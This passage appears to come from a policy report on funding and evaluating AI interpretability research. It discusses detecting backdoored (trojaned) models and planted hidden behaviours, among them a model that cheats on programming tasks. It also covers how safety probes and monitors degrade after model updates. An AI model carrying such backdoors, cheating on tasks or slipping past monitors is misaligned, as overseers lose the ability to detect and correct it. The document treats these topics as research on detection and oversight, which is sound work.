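An explanation may be convincing and false. One TrojAI group built a system that reconstructs the trigger hidden in an image classifier, describes it in words and draws a clearer picture of it. In a contest, 100 people saw the system's pictures and tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. When the trigger was a clownfish, 92% chose correctly. When it was the texture of elephant skin, the system described a plate of food with a banana, and only 5% chose correctly, which is worse than guessing. Both descriptions were in fluent English, so a reviewer who saw only the text would have had no reason to trust one more than the other.

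A control is the best protection against this. Another TrojAI experiment trained sparse autoencoders on two small language models, one of which had a trojan triggered by the word "playfully". The researchers expected the trigger to activate unusual features in the trojaned model, and the active features did differ in several layers. But they also differed for a harmless word, "talkative". Without that control, the researchers might have reported finding the trojan. They ran a similar control on linear probes, which seemed to detect a trojan from the first layer. When the clean examples included the last word of the trigger, the early-layer probes did no better than chance, because they had only been recognising that word. Probes in later layers still gave good results.

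The same problem arose with one of Sheshadri and colleagues' tools, which pushes a model's internal activity in the direction of honesty. Models steered this way often admitted to faults they did not have. The auditing agent followed up on these false confessions and succeeded in 22.3% of its attempts, against 35.5% with chat alone. All 56 of their models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can be used to measure missed behaviours but not false alarms on clean models. A milestone for certification should include clean models, as TrojAI did, and should penalise tools that report hidden behaviours in them.

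Metrics can also improve without the method becoming more useful, a problem that Nanda's team suspected in its own scores for sparse autoencoders. AxBench shows this more clearly. Choosing features with labelled examples raised the autoencoders' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, while their steering score fell slightly. A programme manager can check for this at every review by plotting the team's preferred metric alongside the team's lead over the baseline on the final task. If the metric climbs for a year while the lead stays flat, the metric has stopped being useful.

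Teams use such metrics because the real test is slow. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools with quick scores on 12 of the models. For a model that cheats on programming tasks, the autoencoder correctly showed features about the format of competition problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

Dependence on one kind of model is the hardest benchmark failure to notice, because nothing looks wrong until the model changes. Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, since training a model narrowly on one behaviour alters a small and fairly readable part of its activity. How the evaluator plants the behaviour also affects how easy it is to find, and the size of this effect is easiest to see against a specific pass mark.

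### A go/no-go decision in numbers

Suppose a sponsor has ten test models, each with one planted behaviour. Auditors who can only send prompts find the behaviour in 40% of such models, close to the 35.5% that Sheshadri and colleagues measured. The sponsor hopes for a tool that finds 70%, so it sets the pass mark at 7 out of 10. If each model is an independent trial with success rate $p$, the chance of passing is

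$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=7}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{10-k}$$

The chance of passing is about 5.5% for a tool that adds nothing ($p = 0.4$) and about 65% for one that does everything the sponsor hoped ($p = 0.7$). So the test rarely passes a useless tool, but it ends a good project more than a third of the time.

| Test models | Pass mark | Tool no better than the baseline passes | Tool that succeeds on 70% fails |
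|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 5.5% | 35% |
| 10 | 6 | 17% | 15% |
| 30 | 21 | under 1% | 41% |
| 30 | 17 | 5% | 4% |

Lowering the pass mark to 6 makes the sponsor less likely to reject a good tool but more likely to accept a bad one. Testing on 30 models helps only if the sponsor also lowers the required success rate below 70%. A sponsor who still required 70%, or 21 out of 30, would reject the good tool even more often than before, because a tool whose true rate is 70% scores below 70% in nearly half of all samples. The pass mark should be between the baseline and the hoped-for rate. At 17 out of 30, the sponsor makes each mistake about once in twenty times.

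These errors compound when a programme has several reviews. If each test uses ten models and a pass mark of 7, a good tool has a 27% chance of passing three separate tests. With 30 models and a pass mark of 17, the chance is 88%. A manager who stops most teams by the third review may therefore be stopping them largely at random.

A sponsor may not be able to supply thirty good test models, as TrojAI's 12 suggest. A rule with three outcomes needs only 16 on average. The sponsor tests the tool on ten models, stops the project if it succeeds on 4 or fewer, and continues if it succeeds on 7 or more. A score of 5 or 6 is inconclusive, so the evaluator adds 20 more models and requires 17 successes out of the combined 30. Under this rule, a useless tool passes about 8% of the time and a good one fails about 7% of the time.

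These calculations assume that the test models are independent and typical, and they may be neither. Sheshadri and colleagues' 56 models share 14 behaviours, so ten models with only three behaviours among them are closer to three tests than to ten. Training method also matters. The best tool's success rate was about 85% on models trained on documents, which implies about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. With a pass mark of 7 out of 10, that tool would pass about 95% of the time on document-trained models and about 1% of the time on demonstration-trained ones. The choice of test models can matter more than the team's work, so a sponsor should fix the mix in advance and run the baseline on the same models. If the baseline does unusually well or badly, the sample was odd, and the sponsor should correct the pass mark before cutting any team's funding.

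Exit criteria can also apply to a tool that passes its tests. If prompting alone reaches the target on a new generation of models, the tool is no longer needed, and the sponsor could write that into the contract as a reason to stop or change the task.

### The same exercise for an ambitious goal

Suppose a team wants a complete account of how a model works. The obvious metric is the share of the model's behaviour that the account explains. The team could write down its explanation, and an evaluator could then choose inputs the team has never seen and measure the percentage of the model's responses that the explanation predicts correctly. This is much better than asking reviewers whether the explanation is insightful, but it causes problems in nearly every part of the milestone.

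The baseline is the easiest to repair. If a model refuses 5% of requests, the rule "it never refuses" predicts 95% of its decisions to refuse or answer. A sponsor can correct for this by measuring how much of the remaining gap an explanation closes:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{share predicted} - \text{share the simple rule predicts}}{1 - \text{share the simple rule predicts}}$$

An explanation that predicts 97% then scores 40%, which is less flattering but more accurate.

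A copy of the model would pass a prediction test perfectly without explaining anything, and a smaller network trained to imitate the model would come close to doing the same. To rule these out, the sponsor has to limit the size of the explanation or require that a person can follow it. ARC could count the bits in an explanation of a network with ten parameters, but nobody knows what limit would be reasonable for a model with billions. A limit that is too strict would exclude true explanations of complicated things.

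Predicting what happens after an intervention is a better test. The evaluator might switch off a component or swap one concept for another, as in the Dallas study, and ask the team to predict the new answer. A model trained only to imitate ordinary responses would be little help with these predictions. But the evaluator has to choose the interventions, and a team that explained one mechanism thoroughly would score very differently depending on whether that mechanism was tested.

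Tests on unseen inputs can also miss rare behaviour. If a hidden trigger appears in one request out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of not containing it. An explanation could then score 100% while overlooking the model's most dangerous behaviour.

Measuring how much of a model's internals a team has explained, rather than how much of its behaviour, requires knowing what there is to find. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created an artificial problem whose true features they knew beforehand, and found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. The true features of a real model are unknown, so a team could report thousands of plausible features and the sponsor could not tell whether they made up 9% of the total or 90%.

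Setting the threshold is the hardest part. In the hidden-behaviour example, 17 out of 30 made sense because the sponsor knew what auditors could do without the tool and what rate would be useful. Every method currently scores zero on Leo Gao's strictest tests of a complete explanation, so no pass mark could distinguish between projects. Sponsors can still use the weaker tests to compare one year's work with the last, or to check a specific claim by the team. They cannot yet work out how often a test would end a project that would have succeeded, because no project on a full-sized model has succeeded.

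## What studies of other sciences found about the two models

No published study appears to compare milestone-driven and investigator-initiated funding for interpretability research. Such a study would be difficult because DARPA dropped the common tests that could have given the Explainable AI teams comparable scores, and NSF has funded interpretability mostly through awards with broader purposes. The nearest evidence comes from biology, energy technology and small defence firms.

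It is hard to tell from comparisons of whole programmes why DARPA or NSF does better in a given field, because the two agencies differ in several ways at once. Sponsors may choose better or worse topics than researchers do. Researchers may take more risks when an early failure doesn't end their funding. A manager who follows the work closely may rescue a project or disrupt it. One agency may also pick better researchers.

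### Why a sponsor might tolerate early failure

Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, makes the economic case for patience with a model of someone who works for an employer over two periods. In each period she succeeds or fails. She can use a conventional method, whose success rate $p$ everyone knows, or a new one that looks worse at first, with an expected rate $q$ below $p$. If the new method succeeds once, her estimate of it rises to $q_S$, which is above $p$. Manso calls it "exploitation" to stay with the conventional method. "Exploration" means trying the new method, keeping it if it works and otherwise going back. Exploration produces more successes in total when

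$$q \;\ge\; p - \frac{p\,(q_S - p)}{1 + (q_S - p)}$$

A new method can be worth trying for the information it provides, even if it is less likely to work at first than the conventional one. Suppose a researcher has two periods of work, the conventional method works half the time, and one success with the new method would raise its estimated chance of success to 80%. The new method is then worth trying if its initial chance is at least about 38%, even though it will probably fail the first time. That threshold falls when she has more time to use what she learns. With ten periods and the same 50% and 80%, it is only about 14%.

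The employer and the worker may want different things, however. If the employer fires people who fail in the first period, the worker is safer using the method that succeeds 50% of the time than the one that succeeds 40% of the time, even though the second is better for the employer. Manso finds that the best contract for exploration tolerates early failure, or even rewards it, and pays well for late success. Under this contract, a worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails, because the conventional method is more likely to succeed at first and an early success is therefore weak evidence that the worker used it.

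Manso finds that the threat of termination pushes people towards familiar methods but also keeps them working. Either effect can dominate, so he does not conclude that sponsors should never stop a project. He also finds that exploration requires quick feedback, because workers who don't know how they are doing waste time on bad ideas. A go/no-go review combines feedback with the threat of termination. A sponsor could keep the feedback and drop the threat, at least in the first year.

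This theory is about people who respond to rewards, and a laboratory experiment by Manso and a colleague supported it. The theory also assumes that the employer can tell success from failure, which is easier with a sales target than with an explanation of a neural network.

### Patience and freedom in biology

In 1980 Mario Capecchi of the University of Utah asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. He spent most of the grant on it anyway. The method worked within four years, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for it. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tell this story because Capecchi took a large personal risk. He said his NIH funding would have ended if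 he had not obtained strong results in time.

One study tested whether scientists take more risks when their funder makes it safer to do so. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a non-profit, typically appoints biologists for five years and usually renews them at least once. It funds "people, not projects", so investigators can drop an idea without asking permission. The first renewal review is lenient, and anyone who loses an appointment gets two more years of funding to wind down. A standard grant from the US National Institutes of Health funds a project with defined aims for three to five years, and the renewal panel expects results.

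The study compared 73 Hughes investigators appointed from 1993 to 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes in the same fields and mostly depended on NIH grants. The researchers dropped people who had no counterpart in the other group, which left 69 Hughes investigators and 348 prize winners. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled Hughes investigators before the appointments and compared how each group's output changed. Appointment to Hughes raised the number of papers by 39%, the number among the most-cited 5% by 55%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by about 96%.

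Hughes investigators also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before their appointment. Their topics were newer and overlapped less with their own earlier work. The two groups' output looked much the same for three years, and the Hughes group did better only after four or five. A sponsor who compared them in the third year would have concluded that the extra freedom made no difference.

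Hughes ended the appointments of about 15% of investigators at the first review and 28% of the rest at the second, so roughly four in ten were out by the end of two terms. Success in the preceding term made little difference to the first decision but a clear difference to the second, which is close to the policy that is optimal in Manso's theory.

The study's main weakness is that Hughes did not appoint people at random, and its panels may have been good at spotting scientists who were about to do something bold. The increase in failures counts against the simplest version of this objection, because a programme that merely picked stars would probably not have produced more of them. Another weakness is that Hughes investigators had larger budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. The programme also combined long appointments with freedom, lenient early reviews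 and detailed feedback, so the study cannot show which of these mattered most.

Hughes and NIH both let scientists propose their own questions, so the study compares two forms of investigator-initiated funding, and neither resembles DARPA. An NSF grant falls between the two. The lead researcher can usually change course without penalty, as a Hughes investigator can, but she has to win her next grant in open competition, as an NIH grantee does, and early results help. The freedom may therefore help her less than it appears to, because a bold project that fails in year two leaves her with little to show reviewers in year three.

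### Whether peer reviewers avoid risky proposals

Capecchi's reviewers were wrong about one project, which is weak evidence about peer review in general. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) summarises the wider evidence. Boudreau and colleagues (2016) found that reviewers systematically marked down more novel proposals. Findings are mixed on whether reviewers can predict which projects will do well. Li and Agha (2015) examined nearly 30 years of NIH grants and found that better-scored proposals led to somewhat more papers and citations. Fang and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the same grants and found that the scores predicted results only at the very top of the ranking.

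In the Hughes study, the Hughes investigators could still apply for NIH grants. Reviewers scored their applications worse than those of the prize winners, although the Hughes investigators were publishing more of the most-cited work. The researchers see this as a sign that NIH review crowds out exploration, but they acknowledge another possible explanation, that people with secure funding may put less effort into their applications.

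ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version of DARPA, collects outside reviews of every full proposal but does not have to follow them. A programme director recommends which proposals to fund, and the agency's director nearly always agrees. Using the agency's internal records for 2009 to 2015, Goldstein and Kearney found that about half of the projects it funded would have been rejected if it had simply chosen the proposals with the highest average review scores. Programme directors favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative" and those on which reviewers disagreed, especially if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic.

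The low-scoring projects did as well on average as the others on short-term measures of publications, patents and progress towards the market. Perhaps the directors knew something that the scores left out. Or scores in that range may carry little information, as the reanalysis of NIH grants suggests, in which case a director picking at random from the same proposals might have done equally well. Nobody knows what the rejected high-scoring proposals would have produced, so the study can't show which explanation is right. In either case, letting directors select the projects gave the agency a more adventurous set with no early sign of a loss.

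NSF's programme officers have much the same power, but they need enough reviews to detect disagreement, and NSF now requires only two. ARPA-E's reviewers were judging proposals aimed at a target the agency had already set, so they mostly disagreed about whether an idea would work. Interpretability reviewers may also disagree about the field's goals, so a programme officer who backed every divisive proposal would be taking sides on those goals as well as accepting technical risk.

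### Managers who change projects midway

Programme directors at ARPA-E review each project every quarter and can change its length or budget or end it. *Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) used the agency's internal data and found that directors changed projects often, and timelines more often than budgets. The changes responded more strongly to poor performance than to good performance. Still, *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018), which describes the same data, reports that increases in both budget and length were more common than cuts. Projects that missed major milestones were far more likely to be ended.

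So hands-on managers typically responded by giving projects more time. This fits Explainable AI, which seems to have kept all eleven teams, but differs from the popular picture of an ARPA agency, in which teams risk being cut at every review.

Goldstein and Kearney argue that active management lets an agency take bigger risks at the start because it can limit the losses later. They found that projects whose time or money was reduced produced fewer short-term results than projects that ended up the same size without being cut, which suggests that managers cut the right ones. However, some of the difference may be a result of the cut itself. A team that plans for three years and learns in month 15 that it has only three months left may have no finished work to publish, while a team that planned for 18 months has organised its work to finish by then. The data also include no similar projects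 that managers left alone, so the study describes how active management works in practice but cannot show that it produces better research.

### Who chooses the topic

The cleanest comparison comes from the US Air Force, which for a time ran two kinds of funding competition side by side in a federal programme for small firms. In the conventional competitions, the Air Force specified what it wanted, often in great detail. One topic was a durable substitute for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also held open competitions, in which a firm could propose any technology that the Air Force might need. Both kinds used the same review process and sometimes the same reviewers.

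Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, studied 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had not won such an award before. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the available budget determined the cutoff for awards. Firms just above and just below the cutoff were probably similar, so a jump in later success at the cutoff is good evidence that the award caused it. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, deals with selection better than the Hughes study could, because it compares winners with near-winners of the same competition.

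| Outcome after the competition | Average in the sample | Effect of winning an open award |
|---|---|---|
| Later defence contract outside the small-firm programme | about 17% | +11.4 percentage points |
| Venture capital investment | about 7% | +12 points |
| A patent | about 11% | +8.9 points |
| A highly original patent | about 4% | +7 points |

Winning a conventional award had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, although conventional awards were worth about $150,000 over nine months and open awards only about $50,000 over three. Winning a conventional award did make a firm more likely to win further awards from the same small-firm programme. Policymakers dislike these repeat awards because some firms live on them without ever selling anything to the military.

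Open competitions also attracted younger firms with fewer defence contracts, so the new applicants might explain the result. To test this, Howell and colleagues controlled for the firms' characteristics and technologies. They also found that firms that had previously applied to conventional competitions gained from open awards too. Finally, they used software to measure how specific each conventional topic was, and found that winning a conventional competition did increase patenting when the topic was vaguer. This last result matters most because it ties the effect to the topic itself. Their explanation is that firms knew of useful technologies that the Air Force had not heard of or had not realised it could use. One of the researchers, Rathje, worked for the Air Force, which gave the team inside access, but outside referees reviewed the paper before the *Journal of Political Economy* published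 it in 2025.

This finding has limited bearing on DARPA's Explainable AI program, whose teams chose their own methods. A call for a replacement for silver paint is much narrower. The study is stronger evidence against specifying the answer in advance than against specifying the problem. Part of the gain may also depend on the applicants being companies. An open award showed investors that a large customer was interested in a product the firm was already developing, whereas a university laboratory has no product or investors. The awards were also small first-stage payments, after which firms had to compete again for up to $2 million. The open competition therefore gave applicants control of the topic while keeping an early decision point, so its success is not evidence that sponsors should stop checking results.

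### Where the ARPA model is said to fit

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues tried to identify which research problems suit an ARPA agency. They summarise the model as four practices: flexible rules for hiring and contracting, programmes designed by individual managers, project selection based on managers' own judgement, and active management of the chosen projects. They argue that these practices suit a field that meets three conditions.

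The first is a mission with measurable goals and sub-goals. An ARPA-E programme on energy storage in 2010 would only fund ideas projected to cost $100 per kilowatt-hour, a figure every applicant knew how to calculate. The paper's example of a poor fit is the BRAIN Initiative, NIH's effort to revolutionise understanding of the human brain, because nobody has a practical way to measure how well scientists understand the brain.

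Their second condition is that the technology exists but remains largely unexplored. A technology typically improves slowly when few people work on it, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits, and an ARPA programme belongs at the start of this S-shaped curve. Their last condition is that an obstacle keeps private firms from developing the technology themselves. New energy technologies need a great deal of capital and face established competitors from the first day, whereas a promising drug has a well-worn path from a start-up to a large company.

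Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues also explain how an agency famous for breakthroughs can use milestones, even though Manso's theory implies that milestones discourage researchers from exploring. They argue that the programme managers do the exploring. A manager chooses an unfashionable problem, backs several teams with competing approaches and expects some to fail. Managers can take these risks because they typically leave after three to five years, so they have no long career at the agency to protect. The short stay also makes them less accountable, since a programme may not succeed or fail until its manager has gone.

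Explainable AI broadly fits this description. Its managers tolerated failure when they kept the psychology team despite its missed milestone. DARPA has varied in how strictly it enforces milestones. In the 1960s and 1990s it mostly focused on choosing the right people, while two of its directors, George Heilmeier in the 1970s and Tony Tether from 2001, put more weight on go/no-go reviews. Evidence about "the DARPA model" therefore depends on which decade was studied.

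These conditions are a considered opinion, but nobody has tested them against results. The studies of ARPA-E also involve many of the same people. Azoulay and Fuchs sat on the committee that assessed the agency for the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, and Goldstein and Kearney worked for the agency as consultants. Kearney is also an investor at a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies. The committee's report, *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), praised the freedom that the agency gives its programme directors, but noted that the data covered only six years and that these practices neither guarantee success nor are always necessary for it.

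### What carries over to interpretability

Interpretability experiments are faster than most experiments in biology and energy. Under its two-week limit on open exploration, Nanda's team could try and abandon a dozen ideas in a year. In Manso's terms, a one-year project can have ten periods or more, so long shots become worth trying. The speed also weakens the case for letting a team go a long time without results. A biologist with no results after a year may still be running one experiment, but an interpretability team has probably seen many ideas fail by then, and a sponsor can reasonably ask what it learned from them. The lag of four or five years in the Hughes study is therefore a poor guide to how long a sponsor should wait for a better detection tool. It may be a better guide for ambitious work like ARC's, where a yearly score can miss progress.

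Manso considers useful feedback as important as patience, and fast experiments don't guarantee it. Under DARPA's model, a team hears from its manager every month or quarter, while an NSF grantee may hear almost nothing between the award and the next proposal. Public benchmarks such as AuditBench can provide some of the missing feedback without the threat of ending the grant, provided the grantee runs the full test rather than a quick substitute.

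The Air Force gained from open competitions because applicants knew things it did not. That is even more likely in interpretability, where Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI employ many of the leading researchers and methods change within months. If an agency specifies a method in its call, such as sparse autoencoders, the field may have downgraded that method by the time the money arrives. But the same companies make an open competition riskier, because academics may propose work that a company will finish first. The ARPA condition about neglected problems helps here, because a sponsor could name a problem that companies have little reason to solve, such as certifying a model for military use, and let applicants choose how to attack it.

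The Hughes result is also harder to apply to interpretability because AI companies employ many of the field's proven researchers, including Nanda, Gao and Lindsey. Hughes gave freedom to people who had already proved themselves, but a government programme for universities can't appoint researchers while they work for companies. It would have to rely on younger researchers, for whom there is less evidence that freedom leads to better work.

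The hardest difference to get around is that interpretability has no agreed measure of success. The Hughes study counted citations, the Air Force study counted contracts and patents, and ARPA-E had a price per kilowatt-hour. Interpretability researchers can count the same things, but a paper may collect many citations even if its method performs worse than prompting. Success is easier to measure on a specific task. A tool that finds planted behaviours has a success rate, so in that respect it meets the first ARPA condition about as well as a battery does. The goal of a complete account of a large model is more like that of the BRAIN Initiative. Researchers can test particular claims about a model by intervening on it, which makes the comparison with the brain a little too pessimistic, but a sponsor still can't tell how much of the model those claims cover.

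Tolerating failure costs more in a field with no single measure of success. The employer in Manso's model forgives an early failure because she will recognise a late success, and a sponsor who can't do that may go on paying for a project that is stuck. Hughes had no single measure either. At renewal, each investigator submitted five papers and a short plan and defended them before a panel of eminent scientists from outside the programme. A sponsor of ambitious interpretability could copy this, with a lenient first review and a demanding second one. The panel's decisions would depend heavily on whether it applied Gao's standards or Nanda's.

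## Setting the length of an award when models change every year

Biologists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute needed four or five years to pull ahead of their peers, and the cells they studied did not change in the meantime. An interpretability team that takes five years will probably finish long after most people have stopped using the model it started with. This turnover seems to favor awards of a year or less, but a sponsor also has to consider the delay between a call for proposals and the first result.

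### How fast the models change

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark scores into one index of capability. GPT-4 led that index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI reports that no model since has led for as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the median leader lasted about seven weeks, and the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. At that rate, the lead would change about 7 times during a 12-month award, 22 times during a three-year award and 36 times during a five-year award.

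Those totals overstate the problem, because a new leader may differ little from the old one. In September 2026 the top three models scored 166, 164 and 162 on the index, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Universities also mostly study open-weight models, the best of which have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The lag is longer in some areas, and reached six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026.

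Four months is short compared with any grant, and many researchers choose to work with models that are much further behind. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi et al., November 2026) used 11 open-weight models, all from 2024, and every experiment ran on two graphics cards. Older, smaller models are cheap to run, and other researchers have already studied them.

### Where the time goes in a three-year grant

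Suppose NSF posts a call on 1 March 2027, closes it three months later and takes its recent average of about six and a half months to decide. The winning professor's current students are busy, so new ones start the following autumn and need a year to produce a paper.

| Date | Event | Months since the call | Changes of leading model since the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of May 2027 | Proposals due | 3 | 2 |
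| Mid-December 2027 | Decision | 9.5 | 6 |
| January 2028 | Grant starts | 10 | 6 |
| September 2028 | New students start | 18 | 11 |
| September 2029 | First paper | 30 | 18 |
| December 2030 | Grant ends | 46 | 28 |

The team publishes 30 months after the call but spends only 12 of those months on research. Shortening the award would not reduce the other 18. A one-year grant on this schedule would end in December 2028, four months after the students arrived. A short award therefore suits teams that already have people free to start.

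For a finding about one particular model, the important quantity is how long anyone can still use it after publication:

$$U = V - D - W$$

Here $V$ is how long people keep using the model after the team chooses it, $D$ is the delay between choosing it and starting work, and $W$ is the time the work takes. Suppose $V$ is 24 months. If the proposal names the model in May 2027, $D$ is 15 months and $W$ is 12, so the finding arrives three months after people stop using the model. If the team chooses the model on the day the students start, $D$ is zero and people can use the finding for a year. Letting teams choose late gains 15 months, regardless of the length of the award.

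The 24-month figure is an assumption, and the formula matters only for findings that lose their value when the model changes. Researchers have recently tested how many findings do.

### What carries over from one model to the next

Many interpretability tools are directions in a model's activity, like the difference in means that Wu and colleagues tested. Researchers can use harmful and harmless requests to compute a direction for refusal. Adding it while the model runs makes the model refuse harmless requests too.

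Armstrong and colleagues tested whether a direction found in one model works in another. They ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fitted a linear map from one model's activity to the other's. They then passed the direction through the map and used it on the second model. Their score compares its effect with that of the second model's own direction:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{own}} - E_0}$$

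$E$ is the size of the effect, such as the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, and $E_0$ is its value without any direction. The team tried this on pairs of models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They tested a direction for refusal and another for picking the correct answer to a multiple-choice question.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correct answers, school science | Correct answers, common misconceptions |
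|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| Ordinary questions plus prompts of the kind the tool handles | 102% | 88% | 98% |
| Mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |
| None (a random direction) | 1% | −150% | −6% |

A negative score means the tool did worse than no tool. For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to raise recovery from about half of the effect to all of it.

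The reason is geometric. Let $c$ measure how much of the direction the map's prompts cover, from 0 if their activity never varies along it to 1 if it varies strongly. If the two models' activity corresponds linearly, the expected angle $\theta$ between the carried direction and the model's own satisfies

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

where $\kappa \ge 1$ depends on the pair of models. Ordinary questions gave $c = 0.88$ for refusal, which allows an angle of up to 28 degrees even in the best case, $\kappa = 1$. The extra prompts raised $c$ to 0.995, which cuts the limit to about 6 degrees. A team can calculate $c$ without any labelled data from the new model, so a sponsor could ask for it before paying anyone to rebuild a tool.

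This supports long awards, with some limits. The team could rebuild the refusal direction in the new model from the same 32 prompts and recover 97% of the effect, so carrying it over saved no work. Carrying over the direction for science questions saved only the work of labelling about 25 questions. The 11 models also belong to one generation, so the study is stronger evidence that tools transfer between companies' models than that they transfer from 2024 models to 2026 models. Armstrong and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoder features or circuits.

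*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reuses probes across models without fitting a map between them. It describes each input by the distances between the model's activity on that input and its activity on several hundred fixed reference inputs. Any model can produce these distances, so a probe trained on one model's distances can be applied to another's. On average, the reused probes kept at least 85% of their advantage over chance. On the misconceptions questions, however, they kept only about 58%, as ROC-AUC fell from 0.891 to 0.725. Some transfers failed even though a new probe could easily have read the same property from the new model.

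A funder who wants tools that work in practice should care most about how well a tool works after a company updates the model but not the tool. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes to flag harmful requests and set thresholds that also flagged 1% of harmless ones. They then ran 18 tests of the same probes and thresholds on newer versions of the models, covering 16 public updates. In 11 tests, the rate of false alarms at least doubled or fell by at least half. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

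The probes still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost as well as before. ROC-AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, so an evaluator who checked only that metric would have seen nothing wrong. When Shire and Kim reset the threshold using stored harmless requests, the false alarm rate returned to 1% in all nine tests of their first group. This repair takes little work, but a university team whose grant has ended may not be there to do it.

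Fine-tuning (further training on new data) can do more damage. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports large drops in monitors' ROC-AUC in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, but rarely after quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision. According to Shire and Kim, the study also found that realigning the updated model's activations with the original's, without labels, fixed all 111 cases that needed repair in one set of tests.

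Circuits depend more on the model's design. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares two designs for attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. In models whose heads share some parts to save memory, circuits were concentrated in one or two heads on all three tasks. In models with the older design, circuits spread across tens to hundreds of heads and changed between easy and hard inputs. The paper attributes the difference to the design rather than the number of parameters. A finding that one head controls a behaviour may therefore not hold for the next model, even if that model is no larger.

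The method for finding the circuit can still be used when the model changes. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes software that ran one discovery method on six families of small models without tuning it for each family, and each run took between 86 seconds and about six minutes. A run on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would take far more computing, and a person would still have to work out what each new circuit does, as in the Dallas study.

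Sparse-autoencoder features fall somewhere in between. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), researchers moved features from a model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. Probes built on the transferred features worked reasonably well on most datasets, but not on code and language datasets until the researchers retrained them.

Applicants should therefore state which of their claims are about one model and which are about models in general. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) offers a way to do this by listing the respects in which a mechanism in one model might match a mechanism in another, and criteria for predicting which mechanisms will recur. The paper tests only one simple kind of attention head, in models of up to 410 million parameters, so the criteria aren't established.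 But reviewers can already ask applicants which other models a claim should hold for and how they will check. Theory is less affected by model turnover, since a new commercial model doesn't make work like ARC's on small networks out of date.

### What longer awards do for researchers

A long award can still make sense if methods and theory remain useful as models change and researchers use the extra time well. The most direct evidence comes from a survey in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023). Myers and Tham asked academics across the United States how a hypothetical grant would change their research, randomly varying its size from $100,000 to $2 million and its length from two to ten years.

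Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Myers and Tham infer that job security and long grants reinforce each other. A tenured professor keeps her job if a risky project fails, but an assistant professor faces a tenure decision on a fixed date however long the grant lasts. Longer and larger grants also made researchers less concerned with speed, which suggests that much of the racing in science is for money. All these effects were small, and researchers strongly preferred more money to more time when asked to choose.

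These answers came from people in every field and concern hypothetical grants. They are still evidence against the idea that a five-year award will by itself lead an interpretability group to take more risks, especially if its members are mostly students and junior professors. A sponsor who wants them to take risks would have to offer something closer to a secure job.

By contrast, *In Research, Time is as Important as Money*, an article about standard NIH grants, reports that a grant's length predicts its results at least as well as its size. But NIH reviewers decide both, and they may give more years to the proposals they expect to succeed. Both findings could also be true, since researchers may undervalue time when they fill in a survey and benefit from it anyway.

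The clearest harm comes from gaps between grants. Good Science Project, which promotes reform of science funding, summarises a study of laboratories that waited 30 days or more for a renewal. In laboratories with one NIH grant, staff earnings fell by about 20% relative to laboratories without a gap. Earnings did not change in laboratories with several grants, probably because they could shift money between grants. Interpretability staff who leave a university may well earn more at an AI company, but the university still loses them.

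This affects students most. A doctorate takes four to six years, and a student who joins in September 2028 under the calendar above has 28 months of funding left. A one-year award pays for about a fifth of a doctorate. A sponsor can keep each student's career from depending on one project by funding people and projects separately, for instance with five-year fellowships alongside one-year project awards. A student on a fellowship could move to a new model every autumn without seeking new funding.

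### Four ways to adapt an award

The simplest remedy is a clause that lets a team change the model it studies. NSF grantees can usually do this already, but a contract that fixes the test models has to allow it explicitly. Once the models change, results from different years are no longer comparable, and a team might switch to models that suit its tool. The sponsor can limit both problems by having the evaluator choose the new models and keeping one old model in every test as a reference. The sponsor also has to budget for more computing, because each new open-weight model may be larger than the last.

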